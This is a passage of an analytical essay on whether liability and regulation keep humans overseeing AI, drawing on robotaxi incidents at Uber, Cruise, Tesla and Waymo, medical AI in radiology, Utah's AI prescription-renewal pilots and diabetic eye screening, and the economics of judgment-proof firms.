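Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused the success. Their main evidence is that Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence. Yet they also say regulation played only a "small but helpful role". These claims are hard to reconcile, because a regulator took away Cruise's licence.

### Uber: a driver who wasn't watching

The fatal Uber crash that Htin discusses happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software kept changing its classification of her, and it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software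 was driving.

Uber still had a driver in the car when it crashed, though it had cut the test crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The driver wasn't watching the road. The crash therefore supports premise 1, that AI fails in costly and unexpected ways, but counts against premise 2, because a human was there to check the AI and didn't catch the failure.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Uber closed its Arizona programme in May and did not resume autonomous driving on public roads until December. Its customers hardly reacted, and the value of trips and deliveries they booked through Uber rose 45% in 2018.

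Investors also kept funding Uber's self-driving unit. In April 2019, Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank invested $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. In December 2020, Uber sold it to a rival, Aurora, at a valuation of about $4 billion, and invested $400 million in Aurora at the same time. By then the pandemic had cut demand for rides and Uber was shedding businesses that lost money. The self-driving unit was losing about $500 million a year. The death set the unit back by months and damaged its reputation, but cost looks like the more direct reason for the sale.

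The truck maker Paccar is a rare example of a private company asking for a human. Aurora began running Paccar's trucks without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, and within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at Paccar's request. Aurora said it didn't need the observer for safety.

### Cruise: a crash and a concealment

Cruise did remove the driver, and in August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. A person at the wheel might have hit her too, but would probably have realised that someone was under the car.

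Cruise's staff showed officials a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that the staff had meant the video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection kept interrupting it. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide. It also recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

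Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines and reportedly settled with the victim for between $8 million and $12 million. Together, these came to at most about 0.14% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. GM attributed its decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition, and both problems had worsened during the 14 months when Waymo carried paying passengers and Cruise did not.

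Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right that the licence mattered. But Waymo had also removed the driver in the same city and kept its permits, so the DMV did not punish Cruise for that alone. Cruise might have kept its permits if it had described the whole crash on the first day.

### Tesla: the monitors leave

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began giving some rides without this safety monitor. By August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*). It is less clear how far Tesla has removed the monitors in other cities.

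Tesla said in July that its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026). The total had passed one million miles by 3 September (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026) and was close to two million by the end of that month, according to a report on Tesla's quarterly results (Su, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, 2026).

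The size of the fleet is harder to determine. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, counted only eight active cars in Austin during one week in September. Eight cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover about 134,000 miles in four weeks, but Tesla added nearly a million in that time. Most of those miles must have come from other cities or from cars that the count missed.

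The pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues from federal crash reports that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its miles, and that remote operators intervened in five cases. The robotaxis have driven so few miles that a handful of crashes either way could change this conclusion.

On 3 September Tesla also began carrying passengers in the Cybercab. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla can't use it if the company ever has to put a driver back. Su reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards.

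Tesla has paid little for any of this so far. Its largest known penalty, the $243 million *Benavides* verdict, concerned a car with a driver and is still under appeal. The award is less than a third of Tesla's profit for the third quarter of 2026. Customers have not abandoned the company's software either. Subscriptions to the supervised version of Full Self-Driving rose 67% to 1.74 million in the year to September 2026, which began shortly after the verdict.

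### Waymo: the defector that prospered

Waymo has carried members of the public without anyone at the wheel since October 2020, when it opened the service in suburbs of Phoenix. By September 2026 it operated in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gives more than half a million rides a week. Investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026, about 17 times the highest valuation of Uber's self-driving unit. It may not be profitable, though. Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo, but the group of newer businesses that includes Waymo lost $4.4 billion in 2024.

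Three analyses compare Waymo's record with that of human drivers.

| What the analysis counts | Who did it | Waymo's miles | Comparison group | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance claims | The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, 2024 | 25.3 million | Insured drivers in the same areas, from 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
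| Crashes | The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), July 2026 | About 50 million | Human drivers | 68% fewer |
| Crashes that injured someone | Waymo, September 2026 | Over 270 million | Human drivers that Waymo considers statistically comparable | 82% fewer |

Lemonade's discount left open what claims cost when nobody on board supervises the car. The most direct evidence comes from Swiss Re's study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024). Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, where average drivers would have had 78 and 26. The reductions were nearly as large compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injury.

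Waymo employees co-wrote the study, but the figures for human drivers came from Swiss Re, which loses money if it underestimates a risk. A bigger weakness is that there were only two injury claims, so the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction runs from about 72% to 99%. Even a 72% reduction would let an insurer charge much less for a driverless car than for an ordinary one. Premise 3 therefore supports removing the driver here, because a firm that bears its own losses saves money by replacing human drivers with a system that causes fewer of them.

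Waymo's own analysis covers more than ten times the distance. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that it also found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo put the difference at 841 injury crashes. Together with the 82% reduction in injury crashes, this implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Waymo chose the comparison, which is a reason for caution. Its software also changes constantly, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about today's cars from older miles.

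The IIHS, which insurers fund, had no such stake in the result. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for autonomous cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The true reduction could therefore be somewhat more or less than 68%, but only a very large error would erase a threefold difference. At the IIHS's rate for human drivers, ordinary drivers would have had only about 1.5 crashes in the 380,000 miles in Tesla's claim.

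A good record on ordinary crashes is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over 270 million miles. A software fault that killed ten people in one evening could outweigh Waymo's whole advantage on deaths so far.

### The people who remain

Waymo removed the driver but not every human. "There is a lot of human components behind the scenes," Reimer told Sataua.

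Remote assistants are the best known of the people who still help driverless cars. When a Waymo car can't determine something, such as whether cones block a lane, it can send a question to an assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path but doesn't steer, and the software decides whether to follow the advice. This is a form of selective review. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

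Cruise needed far more people. It said in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, but the *New York Times* reported that it had 1.5 operations workers per car in total, and that they stepped in every 2.5 to five miles. A taxi that runs all day needs two or three drivers, so Cruise may have saved some labour, but not nearly enough to pay for the technology. Such error costs restrain a firm, because a car that constantly needs help is expensive to run, but they also give the firm a reason to build a car that needs less help.

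Other workers look after the fleet on the ground and make almost no driving decisions. Road crews recover stuck cars, depot workers charge and clean the fleet, and Waymo has paid delivery workers to close doors that passengers left open. Fleet supervisors make broader decisions, such as whether to keep the cars out of an area or suspend service in a city. The ratio of supervisors to cars doesn't seem to be public.

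One assistant for 43 cars is enough only if the cars need help at different times. If each of 3,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, about 30 of the 70 assistants are busy on average. If a tenth of the cars need help at once, the 70 assistants receive 300 requests. A smaller surge occurred in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but many requested confirmation first, and the backlog left cars stopped in the road. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

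Assistants also make mistakes. In January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light in San Francisco after an assistant wrongly told it to proceed, and a moped rider fell. And assistants can't help when a car doesn't detect that it needs help, which most likely explains Waymo's trouble on freeways.

### The freeway bar of November 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. After several of its cars drove into construction zones in May 2026, it paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they could drive past ramp closures (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). It began gradually bringing freeway rides back in late July.

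*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it. Waymo updated its software that day to reduce the problem, but three more cars entered a coned-off closure on 9 November (Rivers, 2026; Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Because the cars share software, they tend to fail in the same situations, as copies of one AI model do.

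On 11 November the California DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. The order applied to Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped all its freeway rides, including those outside California, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

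On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which Rivers says appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already finished that update. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and on 30 November Waymo still had no lasting remedy except keeping its cars off freeways. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has given no timeline, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

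As with freeways, Waymo's fix for school buses fell short. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after the company said it had corrected the fault. Federal investigators are also looking into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January. Premise 1 evidently still holds, even for a company with a very good average safety record.

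While the bar lasts, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. This returns humans to the kind of driving where the software failed. The specialists are there to help Waymo fix the software, and the company will presumably remove them once it has. Its cars on ordinary streets still have no drivers.

### Who imposed the penalties

| Company | Regulators and prosecutors | Courts and victims | Customers and investors |
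|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Arizona stopped its tests after 8 days | Undisclosed settlement | Bookings rose 45% in 2018, and investors put in $1 billion in 2019 |
| Cruise | California suspended its permits after 22 days; fines of $2.1 million | Settlement, reportedly $8–12 million | GM stopped funding after 14 months |
| Tesla | Federal questions about the Cybercab | $243 million verdict, under appeal | Subscriptions to supervised software rose 67% in a year |
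| Waymo | California barred it from freeways 6 days after the Route 101 incident | Two injury claims in 25.3 million miles | More than half a million rides a week |

Regulators did the most to restrain the firms. They acted within days or weeks, while the *Benavides* case has taken years, and this difference in speed matters for premise 4. Customers played little visible part in any of the four histories, and insurers played no visible part.

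The freeway bar also shows that the DMV can act on a risk before it causes harm, which liability can't do. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so there was nobody to compensate, and a court would have had to wait for a car to hit a road worker.

The national pause is the best evidence that the cost of errors restrains firms, because the California DMV has no authority over Phoenix, Miami or Austin. Waymo gave up those rides without an order from California, and a fatal crash there would have cost it far more than the fares. But the choice wasn't entirely voluntary. American law requires carmakers to report and remedy known safety defects, and other states could have followed California. Waymo also needs regulators' goodwill to grow, so an order from one state costs it business in all the others. In August California had approved its expansion across the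 Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026).

Waymo had the same financial reasons to stop in October, when its cars were already entering closed lanes, but it kept going until the DMV stepped in. The DMV's order made Waymo hold back, and cost seems to have led it to hold back further.

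### Why four firms can't settle it

If safety and success were unrelated, rankings of four companies on each would match perfectly one time in 24. A perfect match would therefore be fairly strong evidence of a connection if someone had ranked the companies' safety before knowing how they fared. Narayanan and Kapoor ranked it afterwards, when a failed company's safety culture was bound to look worse. Tesla's outcome is also undecided, and without Tesla the rankings of the other three would match by chance one time in six.

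Other differences could explain the result. Waymo's project began in 2009, years before its rivals', and its parent could afford to lose billions. Better technology could have produced both Waymo's safety and its success, and also made it easier for the company to be patient and open. Cruise had reasons to hurry because its product was weaker and its owner also had to pay for new electric cars.

The comparison also leaves out Argo AI, an apparently careful company that still failed. Argo closed in October 2022, without any scandal like Cruise's, because its backers, Ford and Volkswagen, decided that profits were too far off. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

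Even fewer cases show whether firms that remove the driver suffer for it. Uber's car had a driver when it killed Herzberg, and Tesla has run without monitors on a large scale for only a few months. That leaves Cruise and Waymo, which both removed the driver. Cruise collapsed, while Waymo leads the industry. The difference suggests that firms suffer for removing the human carelessly, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the reply.

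It also does little to reassure anyone worried about the race. In 2025 Uber, whose own attempt at self-driving had failed, began offering Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta. The cars now compete with Uber's human drivers for rides in both cities.

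## Where medicine keeps the clinician and where it does not

In medicine a single error can kill, a licensed person signs for nearly every decision, and malpractice law holds that person responsible. Medicine is therefore where we should most expect the risk of error to keep humans in charge. Yet AI already matches or beats clinicians at some of the work. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed simulation in which Microsoft's system diagnosed cases more accurately than generalist physicians and chose cheaper tests. In the study as Microsoft first reported it in 2025, the physicians worked without search engines or other outside help, which gave the AI an advantage.

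Companies are already investing in AI primary care. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that Oura, which makes smart rings, announced plans in November 2026 to buy an AI-based primary care company, and that an executive at an industry conference talked of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors".

### Radiologists have more AI and more work

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. By July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 950 AI tools for radiology, more than three quarters of the medical AI tools on its list. Most look for one kind of abnormality, measure something, or move urgent scans up the queue. By the end of 2025, the FDA had not authorised any of them to issue a finished report without a radiologist.

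Radiologists have prospered. Deena Mousa reported in a 2025 essay for the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, and that radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015. The Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*.

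The mix of tasks explains much of this. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, teaching, and supervising scans. If AI took over all the interpretation, the same radiologists would be fully employed again once the number of scans grew by about 56%. But the mix of tasks doesn't explain why a radiologist still signs each report.

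Law and payment rules explain more of why clinicians still read scans. Federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. For other scans, Medicare pays one fee for taking the image and another for a physician's interpretation, so a hospital that let AI read alone would give up the second fee.

Liability and insurance also favor keeping the radiologist. Mousa reports that malpractice policies now commonly cover only interpretations that a physician has reviewed. If that is right, radiology is an exception, because evidence that insurers require human approval is generally lacking. The savings from removing the radiologist are also small compared with the risk. Medicare pays roughly $10 for the interpretation of a standard chest X-ray. A hospital that saved this $10 on each image would lose money if it had more than one extra $500,000 payout per 50,000 images.

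Sweden compensates injured patients without requiring proof of fault and pays most radiologists a salary. If American lawsuits and fees were the main obstacle to removing the radiologist, Swedish hospitals should have done it first. They have removed only one of the two radiologists who usually read each mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and the hospitals sent most of them to a single radiologist. This cut the number of readings by 44%. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 developed cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 when two radiologists read everything. The trial didn't test screening without any radiologist.

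Liability and payment therefore can't be the whole explanation. A more basic obstacle is that a radiologist has to notice anything wrong in an image, while most authorised tools look for only a few problems. The Lithuanian company Oxipit has had European approval since 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays by itself only when it finds nothing abnormal. In a Danish study of 1,529 patients, it missed about 1% of abnormal X-rays but could have cleared only 7.8% of all the X-rays.

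General-purpose models could remove this obstacle. On Radiology's Last Exam, a 2025 test of 50 difficult cases, radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. A few months later Gemini 3 Pro reached 51%, ahead of the trainees. Both models are now more than a year old, so the gap with radiologists has probably narrowed.

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could replace many radiologists with AI if regulation allowed it. He suggested having AI read images first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones. For this hospital system, at least, regulation seems to be a bigger obstacle than the expected cost of errors.

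### Jurors and the radiologist who overruled the AI

Even where a radiologist stays, fear of lawsuits can weaken the radiologist's independence. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). They asked 1,334 American adults to read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality, which was a brain bleed for about half of them and lung cancer for the others. The researchers randomly varied what each person learned about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, counting a "no" as siding with the patient.

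| What the participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

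The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged, the share siding with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. For cancer, it rose by about 14 points.

Suppose an AI flags a bleed and the radiologist is 95% sure it is a false alarm. Another scan costs the radiologist almost nothing, because the patient or an insurer pays for it, but dismissing the flag risks a lawsuit if the bleed is real. If radiologists therefore follow every flag, the hospital pays for reviewers who correct none of the AI's false alarms, and patients undergo unnecessary tests.

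Telling people how often the AI raises false alarms removed the effect in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, the reduction was small enough to be due to chance. A hospital could therefore give its radiologists some protection by measuring and recording its AI's error rates, though it would have to get the figures admitted as evidence.

Unlike a real jury, these participants read a short description, answered alone, and heard no expert witnesses or instructions from a judge. Most malpractice claims also end without a verdict. But radiologists act on what they expect a jury to think, so the study may be a better guide to their incentives than to trial outcomes.

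### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can take over prescription decisions from clinicians. State and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, and announced it in January 2026.

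Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The AI checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the case fits the guidelines, the AI sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

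Physician involvement decreases in three phases. Utah has since approved similar pilots by Legion, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health, which issues first prescriptions for acne creams. The Utah Department of Commerce published Legion's terms, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's terms.

| Pilot | A physician approves beforehand | A physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
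|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |
| Legion | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Random sample, monthly |
| Nolla | 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | Sample, weekly |

Doctronic's founders gave Fortune a different description of the company's first phase, saying that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). The drug list has at least nine categories, so physicians would review at least 2,250 renewals instead of 250.

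If physicians found no dangerous renewal among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they found none among 1,250, it could be as high as about 0.24%, or 48 in every 20,000 patients. Doctronic said that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year.

The cost of review explains why Doctronic would want physicians to step back. Politico reported at the launch that a renewal would cost the patient $4. Even a two-minute review by a physician paid $150 an hour would cost $5, more than the whole fee.

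### What the reviewing physicians found

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. After a second physician reviewed these cases, 97% of the recommended renewals had a physician's approval, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*).

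If the AI had acted alone on 10,000 such requests, it would have renewed 7,200 prescriptions. The first physician would have wanted more information about roughly 650 of them, and neither physician would have approved roughly 220 of them. Most of these renewals would probably have done no harm. The state has received analyses that rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk", and after about three months it had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

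Doctronic would have failed Legion's test, which requires more than 98% agreement between physicians and the AI before physicians stop approving renewals in advance. Doctronic's own agreement lists physicians' agreement with the AI as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. A high pass mark may also be unfair, since another physician might have failed Legion's test too. In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the licensing board, officials reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

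The results could overstate how well the AI performs. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they may not have noticed what it failed to ask about. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they learned of it only after it went live. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to adjust doses, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

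The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every decision. This was a good answer to the demand for suspension, but it didn't address the board's main worry, since the pilot exists to find out whether the state can remove that physician.

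The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made a better argument in May in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which pointed out that human renewals are often less careful than the board implied. Busy clinics approve requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without contacting a doctor. But the memorandum conceded that missing medical records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

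They also proposed bringing clinicians back for the riskiest drugs. They wanted to remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. Patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots would have to see a physician after about 90 days and twice a year afterwards, and the AI would have to refer any patient who reported signs of bleeding to a clinician. Clinicians would thus review cases selectively, according to the size of the possible loss. The proposals also cast doubt on the original drug list, because they require laboratory results for several drugs on it, while the same memorandum says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

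The pilot was still in its first phase in about August, seven months after the announcement, though the state had set up a joint working group with the board. The original agreement lasts 12 months from signing, so the pilot needed an extension to continue beyond October 2026. Bruce still included it among Utah's pilots that month, and reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the state's programme (Bruce (2026), *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

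### A malpractice policy for an AI

Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. The agreement also preserves patients' right to sue. On paper, then, the company that removes the physician bears the loss, as premise 3 requires.

State officials found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. If a court had enforced the $200 limit, a patient with a $100,000 injury would have recovered 0.2% of the loss. The company's malpractice policy would not have covered the rest, because liability insurance pays only what the insured company owes. The officials proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the limit for renewals, and their later slides list updated terms that clarify liability.

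How much of the cost of its errors Doctronic would bear was uncertain until a regulator stepped in, and is still partly uncertain. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts haven't decided whether a company like Doctronic has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor, mostly because nobody has brought them the question.

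A clinician can also remain the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised. The state promised not to discipline clinicians for this alone, as long as they had no direct contact with the patient. This protects them from becoming a moral crumple zone, at least before the licensing authorities, but it also removes one of their reasons to look at the case.

### Diabetic eye disease

Since 2018, one kind of medical AI has worked without a doctor approving its results. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In April of that year the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect this damage from photographs taken in an ordinary clinic, with no eye specialist reading them. The system recommends either referral to a specialist or another test in a year, and it gives no result if the photographs are too poor.

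In the 900-patient trial that supported its authorisation, the AI system detected 87% of patients with more than mild diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. It missed about one case in eight. Missing that many brain bleeds would be alarming, but diabetic eye disease usually progresses slowly, and the next annual test offers another chance to find it. A false alarm normally leads only to a visit to a specialist.

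The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the system's diagnostic errors and bought malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous medical AI should do this. Medicare later began paying about $45 per test. If one test in 10,000 led to a $100,000 claim, the claims would cost $10 per test, which the fee could easily cover. The same claims would use up the entire fee for a $10 chest X-ray interpretation.

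The test also reaches patients whom no specialist would have seen. In a trial of 164 young people with diabetes, published in 2024, everyone offered the AI test at a regular appointment completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist were examined within six months. If 200 people have the disease and 22% of them see a specialist who misses nothing, the specialist finds 44 cases, while an AI that tests all 200 and detects 87% of cases finds 174.

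Permission, payment and insurance still didn't make the test common. American insurers had received only about 15,000 claims for it by mid-2023, in a country with tens of millions of diabetics. A clinic has to buy a camera, train staff and find time for the test, whoever is liable for the result.

### Why the clinician leaves one task and stays in another

Eye screening meets three conditions that general radiology mostly doesn't. The task is narrow, the usual error is limited and correctable, and a company agreed to pay for mistakes. Prescription renewals fall in between. Each renewal is a simple decision, but the 190 drugs can cause harm in very different ways, and a missed bleed may be fatal. Utah's proposals would narrow the task and bring physicians back where an error could do serious harm.

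The third condition is a problem for the reply that a firm will keep the human if it bears the loss. Digital Diagnostics agreed to bear the loss, which helped doctors accept a system that diagnoses without them. A company that expects few expensive errors can offer to pay for them to get permission to automate. Full liability then discourages only companies whose AI isn't good enough or whose fees are too low to cover the claims.

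The law also had to allow each change. Utah officials waived the clinician requirement before the pilot had produced any evidence and before they had dealt with the company's attempt to disclaim liability. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can't waive federal requirements, so a less permissive FDA could still stop such pilots.

Narrow permissions can also expand. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny as before. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss, and its founders have talked of letting the AI start some treatments, such as antibiotics. Nolla's AI already has permission to start acne treatment, and Utah has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

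## When removing the human still pays

Digital Diagnostics could accept liability for its eye test because the test rarely makes an expensive mistake. But a firm can also profit from removing people when its AI might do enormous damage, if most of the damage falls on others or comes late enough.

### Firms that can't pay

Suppose a firm would save $10 million a year by handing its decisions to autonomous AI, but doing so would create a 5% chance each year of an error that costs other people $1 billion. The expected harm is $50 million a year, five times the saving, so a firm that could pay the whole $1 billion would keep humans in those decisions. A firm with only $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million a year and removing the humans leaves it $5 million a year better off on average. If the error happens, the victims bear at least $900 million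 of the loss themselves.

The second firm is largely judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm exactly like one that does $30,000. Such people take up activities that do more harm than good and are less careful in carrying them out. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, then spend too little on safety.

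In the AI example, a firm with less than $200 million gains by removing its people, and a firm with more loses. A large company can try to get below that threshold by moving the work into a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes make the parent company pay. But some firms have more to lose than their accounts show, because in bankruptcy the owners would also lose all the future profits of the business.

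Shavell shows that the problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful firm owes nothing under negligence. Suppose human decision-makers cut the yearly chance of the $1 billion error from 5% to 1%, and courts count employing them as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the firm still pays for the remaining errors, so employing people reduces its risk by four percentage points. That reduction is worth more than the $10 million a year they cost only if the firm has more than $250 million to lose. Under negligence, employing them removes the firm's liability entirely, so it keeps them if it has more than $200 million. A firm with $220 million would therefore keep its people under negligence and dismiss them under strict liability.

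People and firms with few assets also have less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. The firms with the fewest assets therefore have the least reason to insure, even though their victims most need them to.

### Losses that come too late

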